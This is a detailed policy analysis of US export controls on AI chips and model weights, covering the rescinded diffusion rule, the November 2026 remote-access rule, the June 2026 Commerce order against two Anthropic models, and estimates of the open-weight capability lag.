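Chips also influence where developers store their weights. A company needs the weights on or near the machines that serve its customers, so it has little reason to send a frontier model to a country where it cannot install advanced chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule covered not just who could import chips but also where companies could deploy them, how they had to secure them and how they could share AI capabilities.

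Chip approvals also gave BIS a practical way to control weights, because officials can count chips and inspect a building more easily than they can trace a copied file. Validated companies had to promise not to train covered models outside the listed countries, or to rent out their chips for that purpose to companies from outside the list. They also had to keep covered weights in approved facilities. If a company broke these promises, BIS could revoke its validation and cut off its future supply of chips.

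But chip controls do much less to stop someone from using a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could just hold the 800-gigabyte file, and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run it. A buyer in the middle group could have obtained far more chips than that through the small-order exception. Even if BIS kept a group from assembling a training cluster, the group might still have the hardware to run a copy.

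### One model in three countries

The developer from the start of this section could easily have hosted its model in the United Kingdom. It could have used the AIA exception to send the weights to its own data centre there or to a British cloud company, provided the site met the security requirements. The exception also covered the chips, with no fixed limit on their number, though a developer with universal validation would have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States.

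In India, the result depended on who ran the data centre. The developer could still use the AIA exception to send the weights to its own site. But the exception did not cover chips there, so for those the developer would need universal validation, ordinary licences from India's allocation or the small-order exception. With validation, it could serve customers from India and fine-tune the model within limits, but it could not train a new covered model there.

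If the developer had instead wanted an Indian cloud company to hold the weights, it would have needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial. National validation might have entitled the Indian company to hundreds of thousands of H100s by 2027, but validated companies could store covered weights only at sites owned or operated by a company from a listed country.

No exception applied to weights sent to China. A licence application for a Chinese operator would have faced a presumption of denial, but the regulation stated no presumption for an American end user, which left a gap for the developer's own data centre in Beijing. The chip controls largely closed this gap. They applied a presumption of denial to any shipment into China, whoever owned the site, and a licence for the weights would have been of little use without advanced chips to run them.

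The developer could still have sold the model's answers without moving the weights. It could have kept them in Britain and served customers in India over the internet. The diffusion rule also added no restriction on serving customers in China this way.

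## Why was the rule dropped, and what took its place?

The diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 22 months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The Trump administration dropped it because it expected the rule to hurt American companies and strain relations with countries outside the group of closest allies. That also ended the licence requirement for model weights, although the best-known objections to the rule had barely mentioned it. BIS returned to narrower controls on chips, mostly aimed at China, and in November 2026 extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

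### Announced, unenforced and finally removed

BIS put the diffusion rule into force on 13 January 2025, two days before its formal publication. It was an interim final rule, which an agency puts into force before taking public comments. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and comments were due the same day, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May, two days before both deadlines, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement staff not to enforce it.

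Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, that it had only begun to rescind the rule, and that the rule would stay in the regulations until the process was complete. GAO reported this in a 2026 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. Many accounts nevertheless treat this announcement as the rescission itself, including ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. The wording of the press release added to the confusion, because a PDF dated 12 May says Commerce "initiated" a rescission, while a web page dated 13 May says it "announced" one.

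| From | What BIS had done | Weights licence in the regulations? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | Put the rule into force | Yes | No; compliance not due until 15 May |
| 13 May 2025 | Announced that it would rescind the rule | Yes | No, on Kessler's instruction |
| 19 November 2026 | Published the rescission | No | Nothing left to enforce |

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it had withdrawn the draft by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had listed a plan to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and replace it with a more streamlined framework. The agenda did not name the portions, so the weights control might have survived.

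In the meantime, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the rescission counted as a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. GAO decided in May 2026 that the planned rescission was not final, so Commerce had nothing to submit yet. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, because it suspended the duties of every company the diffusion rule covered, including the duty to get a licence for weights. Commerce therefore had to send the instruction to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, but it had also told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made the decision hard to present as an internal matter.

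Companies were still subject to a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce. If an American developer had sent covered weights to a Brazilian cloud company in June 2026, the month Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter, ECCN 4E091 would still have required a licence. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that the statute of limitations for export violations is five years, and advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The developer could have argued that it relied on the press release, and the risk of enforcement was probably small while the same administration was in office.

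### What the objectors objected to

Chip makers had the most direct reason to complain, because the rule limited how much they could sell. Nvidia argued that it would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership in technology. Lisa Su, chief executive of its rival AMD, told a Senate committee she was happy to see the rule go and asked for simple rules that allies could follow, as Nextgov reported. Both companies also argued that the limits could push some countries to buy from China instead. This argument served their commercial interests, but it has some merit, because a buyer whose country might use up its allocation had good reason to look for a second supplier.

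The objection from cloud companies is more surprising, since some analysts thought the rule favoured the largest American ones. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at a Senate hearing that the rule signalled to 120 nations that "they couldn't necessarily count on us to provide the AI they ...", according to ABC News. A company that sells computing power worldwide may well value its customers' confidence more than an advantage over local competitors.

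Governments left off the rule's list of close allies objected to their exclusion. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members, and the rule put Poland, for example, in the middle group. The European Commission welcomed the rescission, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits.

None of these statements concerned weights. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the only one of the executives whose main business was training closed frontier models, didn't mention weights either. He told the Senate committee that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed roughly the right way to think, and added that this did not rule out guardrails.

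Commerce's own reasons were just as general. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies and damaged diplomatic relations by putting dozens of countries in a second tier. All of these objections could apply to the weights control, which also required paperwork and treated companies differently according to their home country, but Commerce did not make that argument in the passages that ABC News and Nextgov quoted.

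The silence about the weights control is fairly easy to explain. The control probably covered no model that existed in early 2025, and most foreign customers wanted a model's answers rather than its weights. The chip limits, however, affected orders that companies hoped to fill that year. The rescission is therefore poor evidence that a licence for weights was unworkable or unwanted, because nobody had tried it and its likeliest critics were occupied with the chip limits.

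### The case for keeping it

BIS under the Biden administration mainly made the case for the rule as a whole. In its summary, BIS called the controls necessary for national security and said that the new exceptions and validated data centres would help chips reach users who posed no concern. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) similarly says the rule aimed to spread AI capability to such users and keep American and allied technology from strategic competitors.

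Under these terms, there were answers to the objections. A university in Poland could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A control that named only China would have missed buyers who worked through third countries.

Later events partly support BIS on that last point. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips after the US tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres in nearby countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of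 2027.

The administration that dropped the diffusion rule later required licences for those four countries and Brazil. This lends some support to the view that third countries mattered, but it does not show that BIS also needed to ration chips for Poland and Switzerland.

### Chip policy after May 2025

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement of 13 May 2025. One warned that using Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, "risks violating" US export controls, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Nextgov had reported instead that using them anywhere in the world would be a violation. Commerce was therefore discouraging foreign buyers from choosing Chinese chips on the same day that it dropped a rule that critics said pushed buyers toward them. Another document advised companies on how to prevent diversion.

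The third matters more for weights. BIS warned suppliers that when a cloud company trains AI models for customers headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, this is a red flag that the models might serve military intelligence or help with weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that carried out such training could be added to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

The new guidance only partly replaced red flag 28, the diffusion rule's warning to cloud companies about training covered models for customers from outside the listed countries. The guidance had no size threshold, but it depended on how someone might use the model, which is much harder for a cloud company to know than its size. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded in June 2025 that the gap for rented computing appeared to have reopened.

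In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that supported open-weight models and exports of American AI. Requiring a licence to export closed weights fits poorly with both aims. It would have slowed some exports, and each strong open release could have raised the threshold at which the diffusion rule controlled closed models.

The next change loosened the controls on China itself. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The following month, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The text in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the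 United States, and required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

That decision bears on weights too, because H200s in China make it easier to train comparable models there, whatever happens to American weights.

BIS also confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to chips for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the receiving company was elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports. Kessler's instruction had never suspended that requirement. In July, Commerce eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates, which the diffusion rule had put in the middle group. Most advanced chips for the Emirates still needed a licence, but applicants had a presumption of approval and some named companies needed no licence. A government could now get better terms by negotiating with Washington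 instead of waiting for its allocation.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the 132-page replacement rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026. It appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November and took effect that day. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. The rule's official citation is 91 FR 74970, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

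BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its issuance. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Nvidia had reportedly lobbied against it, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

Under the main new control, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. That threshold is about 750 H100s, less than half of what one company could have imported each year under the diffusion rule's small-order exception.

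National Law Review (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describe several provisions against evasion:

- Data centres that share workloads count as one.
- Access through an intermediary counts.
- An operator that starts serving a Chinese company after installing the chips needs authorisation for the change.
- Operators that already served such companies above the limit had 90 days to get a licence.

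If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence. The one notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, and it doesn't cover anything that generates text, images or software.

The limit is low enough to rule out training at the frontier. By the same rough calculation as before, 750 H100s running at full speed would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, but BIS would count them together if the company linked them for one training run. The limit does much less to stop someone from using a finished model. About a dozen H100s can run a model with 400 billion weights, so 750 could run about sixty copies.

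A second control requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS saw a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries. Commerce also threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations for countries that tolerate evasion, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

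BIS reviews licence applications under both controls case by case, so their effect will depend on decisions it has yet to make. Their legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clear authority over remote access to chips, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS says its 2023 rule already prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies in this way, although some companies had been doing it openly.

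### What became of the weights control

The November rule deleted ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule that extended it to models trained abroad on American chips. It also removed the country tiers, the licence exception for companies from listed countries and the special authorisation for data centres. National Law Review and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) both report the end of the weights control, but neither gives a separate reason for it. Legal 500 adds that the rescission largely formalised the existing position.

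Under the new control, models matter only as a reason to restrict chips. According to A&O Shearman, a licence may be needed when a data centre rents computing power to a customer from an unrestricted country, if that customer trains or supplies models for someone in China. If a Singaporean company rents 5,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client, the supplier of those chips needs a licence. Handing over the finished weights requires no licence under ECCN 4E091. The word "supplies" could also cover a company that runs a model on rented chips and sells the answers to Chinese users.

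| Transaction | Diffusion rule as written | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US developer sends covered weights to a Brazilian cloud company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No specific control on weights |
| Supplier ships 5,000 H100s to a Brazilian cloud company | Licence, counted against Brazil's allocation | Licence, reviewed case by case |
| Supplier ships 5,000 H100s to a Polish company with no Chinese customers | Licence, counted against Poland's allocation | No licence |
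| Chinese company trains a covered model on chips rented in Virginia and takes the weights home | Warning to the cloud company; licence to export the weights | No specific control on weights |

The last row shows the clearest loss. The new control applies to chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that stay in an American data centre. The diffusion rule covered that case by controlling the weights, because only the weights crossed a border. The May 2025 guidance might still stop a training run on those chips if the cloud company suspected a military purpose. BIS could also still send an individual company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for specified exports, as it had already done with Anthropic.

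## What happened when Commerce restricted two closed models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, five months before BIS deleted the weights control, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. A Greenberg Traurig note on Mondaq calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order was broader than the diffusion rule, which had not restricted customers who used a model over the internet while its weights stayed in the United States.

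### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

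The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it in cyberattacks. According to Reddie, officials acted on a report by Amazon researchers, which reached them through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

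Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an is-informed letter to Anthropic. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary.

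According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, "foreign person" covers companies incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5, while a Chinese citizen with permanent residency did not. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the diffusion rule would have exempted if they had permanent jobs.

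The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models that evening and left its older ones running. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem, and called the order a misunderstanding.

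### How Commerce eased it

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026). The exemption covered named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. A source told Reuters that it gave more than 100 companies and institutions access (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*).

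Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. That order makes sense for a licensing office, because Mythos 5 had a short list of users whom officials could check, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public. It seems backwards if the worry was that someone might defeat Fable's safeguards.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian account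 of Reuters' reporting.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Available to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce exempts named US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Back worldwide, with added safeguards | Back for approved US organisations only |

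By the date of the last row, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to anyone, but it said it was still coordinating with the government before opening the model to more partners at home and abroad. It also promised designated officials early access to test future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security before their broad release. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Commerce had kept much of its influence over who could use Mythos 5 after giving up formal control.

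OpenAI accepted a similar limit without any known order. At the government's request, it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and released it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". According to National Law Review, OpenAI reportedly gave the government the right to approve certain customers.

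A July 2026 list of US government actions on AI, also from National Law Review, includes no letter to another model developer like the one Anthropic received. That is weak evidence that none exists, since Commerce does not publish such letters. When BIS used one in April 2025 to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, the only public record was the securities filing in which Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge.

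Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the difference in treatment led some people to suspect the government was targeting Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. The request to OpenAI counts somewhat against that suspicion, because it suggests officials were worried about the newest models in general. If Politico is right that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable, this may explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request.

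### Access as an export

Foreign customers used Anthropic's Fable 5 by typing requests and receiving answers, which did not move the model's weights. Commerce still treated this access as a "release" that needed a licence.

ECCN 4E091 would not have helped Commerce much, because it covered only model weights. To control Fable 5 as a service, Commerce needed to show that the model was an item subject to the export regulations and that a customer who used the model received that item.

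Commerce can defend the first claim fairly easily for weights and source code. But Lutnick's letter named the "models" themselves, which Mondaq says Commerce had never before treated as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

The second claim is harder to defend. A customer who asks Fable 5 to translate a contract learns almost nothing about the weights. Mondaq suggests a narrower reading, that Commerce was worried about harmful outputs. If a model writes working attack code for someone in Moscow, something of military value has crossed the border. But that concern gave Commerce a reason to control only some outputs, and it had ordered Anthropic to get a licence for all of them, including the translation.

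Export controls are also hard to apply to an API. Tech Policy Press observes that they assume separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, but customers can call an API at any time. An exporter can check the buyer before shipping a machine, whereas a model provider would have to know who is behind each request. Greenberg Traurig points out that the request may come from an automated tool inside a customer's own software. An American company with one foreign contractor could break the rules without anyone there knowingly using Fable 5.

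### The two authorities Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. A model that outperforms nearly all human experts at finding software flaws could plausibly qualify. But the section covers technologies, and Commerce applied it to two products from one company. Mondaq suggests that BIS could instead have identified the technical features that concerned it, then published a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet classified elsewhere. Other developers would then have known which features would make a model subject to the control.

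Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can use it to tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick's letter applied equally to people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Toronto. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

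A defender of the order could reply that intelligence services use intermediaries in friendly countries. BIS had made much the same argument for requiring a licence to send weights to any destination. This argument might justify a broad order, but Commerce would still have to explain why it needed to include approved foreign staff at Anthropic, whom it exempted two weeks later.

Commerce's is-informed letters have usually been much narrower than this one. According to Just Security, Commerce has regularly sent them to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for dealings with specific Chinese parties. Such letters often precede a published restriction. Just Security says that this type of letter is not new but that the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

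The essay in the Harvard Law Review also mentions a possible defense for Anthropic in section 734.7, which excludes published software from the export rules. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so in an everyday sense Anthropic had made it public. That argument seems weak, because the exclusion covers software that people may freely pass on, and no customer ever had a copy of Fable 5. It also fits badly with Anthropic's best argument, which is that customers never received the software.

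Three days after the order, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. That view of the authority seems fair for section 4817, which gives Commerce a broad power, but it is too generous for section 744.22 when Commerce applies it to the whole world.

### The cloud opinions and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS had advised otherwise in three opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It said, in substance, that a company does not export its software by letting foreign customers use it remotely, as long as it transfers no technology or source code to them. The cloud industry relied on these opinions for years, and Mondaq notes that they were still on the BIS website after the letter to Anthropic.

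An agency can change its interpretation of its own rules, but the opinions made Commerce's position harder to defend because thousands of ordinary cloud services work the same way as Fable 5. If using a model remotely exports it, a foreign customer who uses an American design program remotely may be receiving an export of that program too.

Congress was considering a bill on the same gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to its rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as an attempt to *clarify* that the law covers certain foreign remote access to US-hosted computing power, which is consistent with Commerce already having the authority. But according to WilmerHale, the House and Senate in that Congress described the bill as an expansion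 of BIS's authority, which would mean Commerce was using a power it did not yet have.

The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. Even if it passes, it may not settle whether a finished model is an item subject to the regulations. The debate has mostly been about renting chips, and a court would still have to decide the question for models.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the United States on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, D.C. It used Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that competitors would pull ahead while it waited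 and that it could not catch up later.

In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion asked the court to set the directive aside. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic, which was already fighting the government in court over the supply-chain label, was not a party. It responded to the suit by thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

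Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court therefore ruled on whether access to a model can be an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that other companies building on American AI still faced the same threat of sudden disruption.

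This could easily happen again. An order that lasts 18 days ends before most lawsuits make much progress, and the developer has the strongest grounds to sue but also the most to gain from negotiating. Anthropic had just filed for an initial public offering at a valuation of $965 billion, and its investors would not have wanted a long fight over whether the government could switch off its products.

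### Speed, and what it cost lawful users

The directive cut off access quickly. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and it was unavailable within hours of the letter. By comparison, BIS never enforced the diffusion rule.

The restriction took effect quickly because Anthropic still held the weights and could turn the models off on its own servers. Commerce's letter would have had no effect on a copy held by someone else, and it could not undo anything foreign users had already done with Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June.

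The shutdown hurt lawful users, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so that figure probably reflects how many people could have used it more than how many relied on it. Customers could go back to older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, so most of them could keep working but lost quality and time. Legion's loss was larger because it had already built Fable 5 into its development process.

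Security teams lost a tool that was harder to replace. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, and they had to stop for two weeks. The government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to an open letter reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Commerce seems to have accepted part of this criticism, since organisations that defend critical infrastructure were among the first to get access back.

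Some of the disruption continued after 1 July. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging.

Critics thought the whole approach was wrong. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that all software has flaws that need patching and that the order contradicted the administration's own AI Action Plan, which promised to spare companies red tape. Anthropic took a more moderate position and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for developers and officials to cooperate on new models, but ten days later Commerce used a secret letter instead.

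### Macron's warning

Lutnick was travelling with President Trump to the G7 summit in France when the dispute became public. At a summit lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron warned about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review. He said this would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

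Macron had good reason to object. France was on the diffusion rule's list of close allies, and a French company could have received even a covered model's weights under a licence exception. The June order gave allies no such advantage. As worded, it applied to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before release.

The episode also led to calls abroad for "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. It is unclear how much these calls will achieve. According to National Law Review, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and many national AI projects build on American or Chinese models. A European bank that wants a model the US government can't cut off might have to choose a Chinese open-weight model, several of which came out during the same weeks. Macron's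 warning is stronger evidence of lost trust than of lost sales, and 18 days is too short to show much effect on sales.

### Did it keep anything from an adversary?

No public evidence shows that the restrictions slowed the spread of dangerous capabilities. Commerce has not named a foreign military or intelligence service that used or tried to use Fable 5, and it has not published the report that led to the order.

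Anthropic published evidence to the contrary. It tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. If that is right, an adversary who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from another model the same day. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for Commerce to check, and the department's own testing centre worked with the company on the case. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extremely strong.

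That evidence concerns only what Amazon had found. Commerce may have worried about what someone else would find next, since a more general way around the safeguards could have given anyone with a Fable account access to Mythos 5's abilities. Nobody had reported such a method by 30 June. For 18 days, outsiders couldn't look for one, and Anthropic used the time to strengthen its safeguards. This is the best argument for the order, but it can't be tested, because any attack the order prevented would have left no evidence.

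The protection also came mostly from the models being off for Americans too, which Commerce had not ordered. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality and block only foreigners, a foreign intelligence service could have tried to get in through an American front company or a stolen account. A government that wanted the same protection for longer than a few weeks would have to keep its own citizens from using the model, or find a much better way to check users' identities.

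## What can a control achieve when comparable weights are free to download?

If an American developer finishes a closed model in January that can write working attacks on web browsers, and a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally good model for this in June, a licence requirement for the American weights can withhold the ability for at most five months. After that, anyone can download the Chinese model. The time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it is the open-weight lag. This lag is the longest that a control on closed weights can withhold any one ability.

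The objection has to be assessed separately for each capability, because a closed model may be ahead overall and have no lead in the skill that worries officials, or the reverse. As long as closed developers keep improving their models, there will always be some things that closed models can do and open ones can't yet, and a control can still protect those. Just Security argues more broadly that export controls may buy time but can't determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread innovation around the world. A control meant to delay dangerous capabilities can succeed without determining who leads, but only if open models lag behind closed ones for long enough to make the delay useful.

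### What the evaluators measured

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind the world's leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model at the time had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis, Epoch found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

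"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled test results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only cyber skills. The institute used 70 short tasks on particular skills, such as reverse engineering, and several simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish by itself. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it got only as far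 as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a longer figure in May 2026 for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran nine sets of tests across cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of solving the task is:

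p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, a model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every additional 400 points multiplies its odds of solving the task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving the same task.

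CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as comparable to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber skills. The release dates imply lags of about six months overall and four months in cyber skills, though the assessment does not give a figure in months.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day | Many benchmarks in one index | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
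| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
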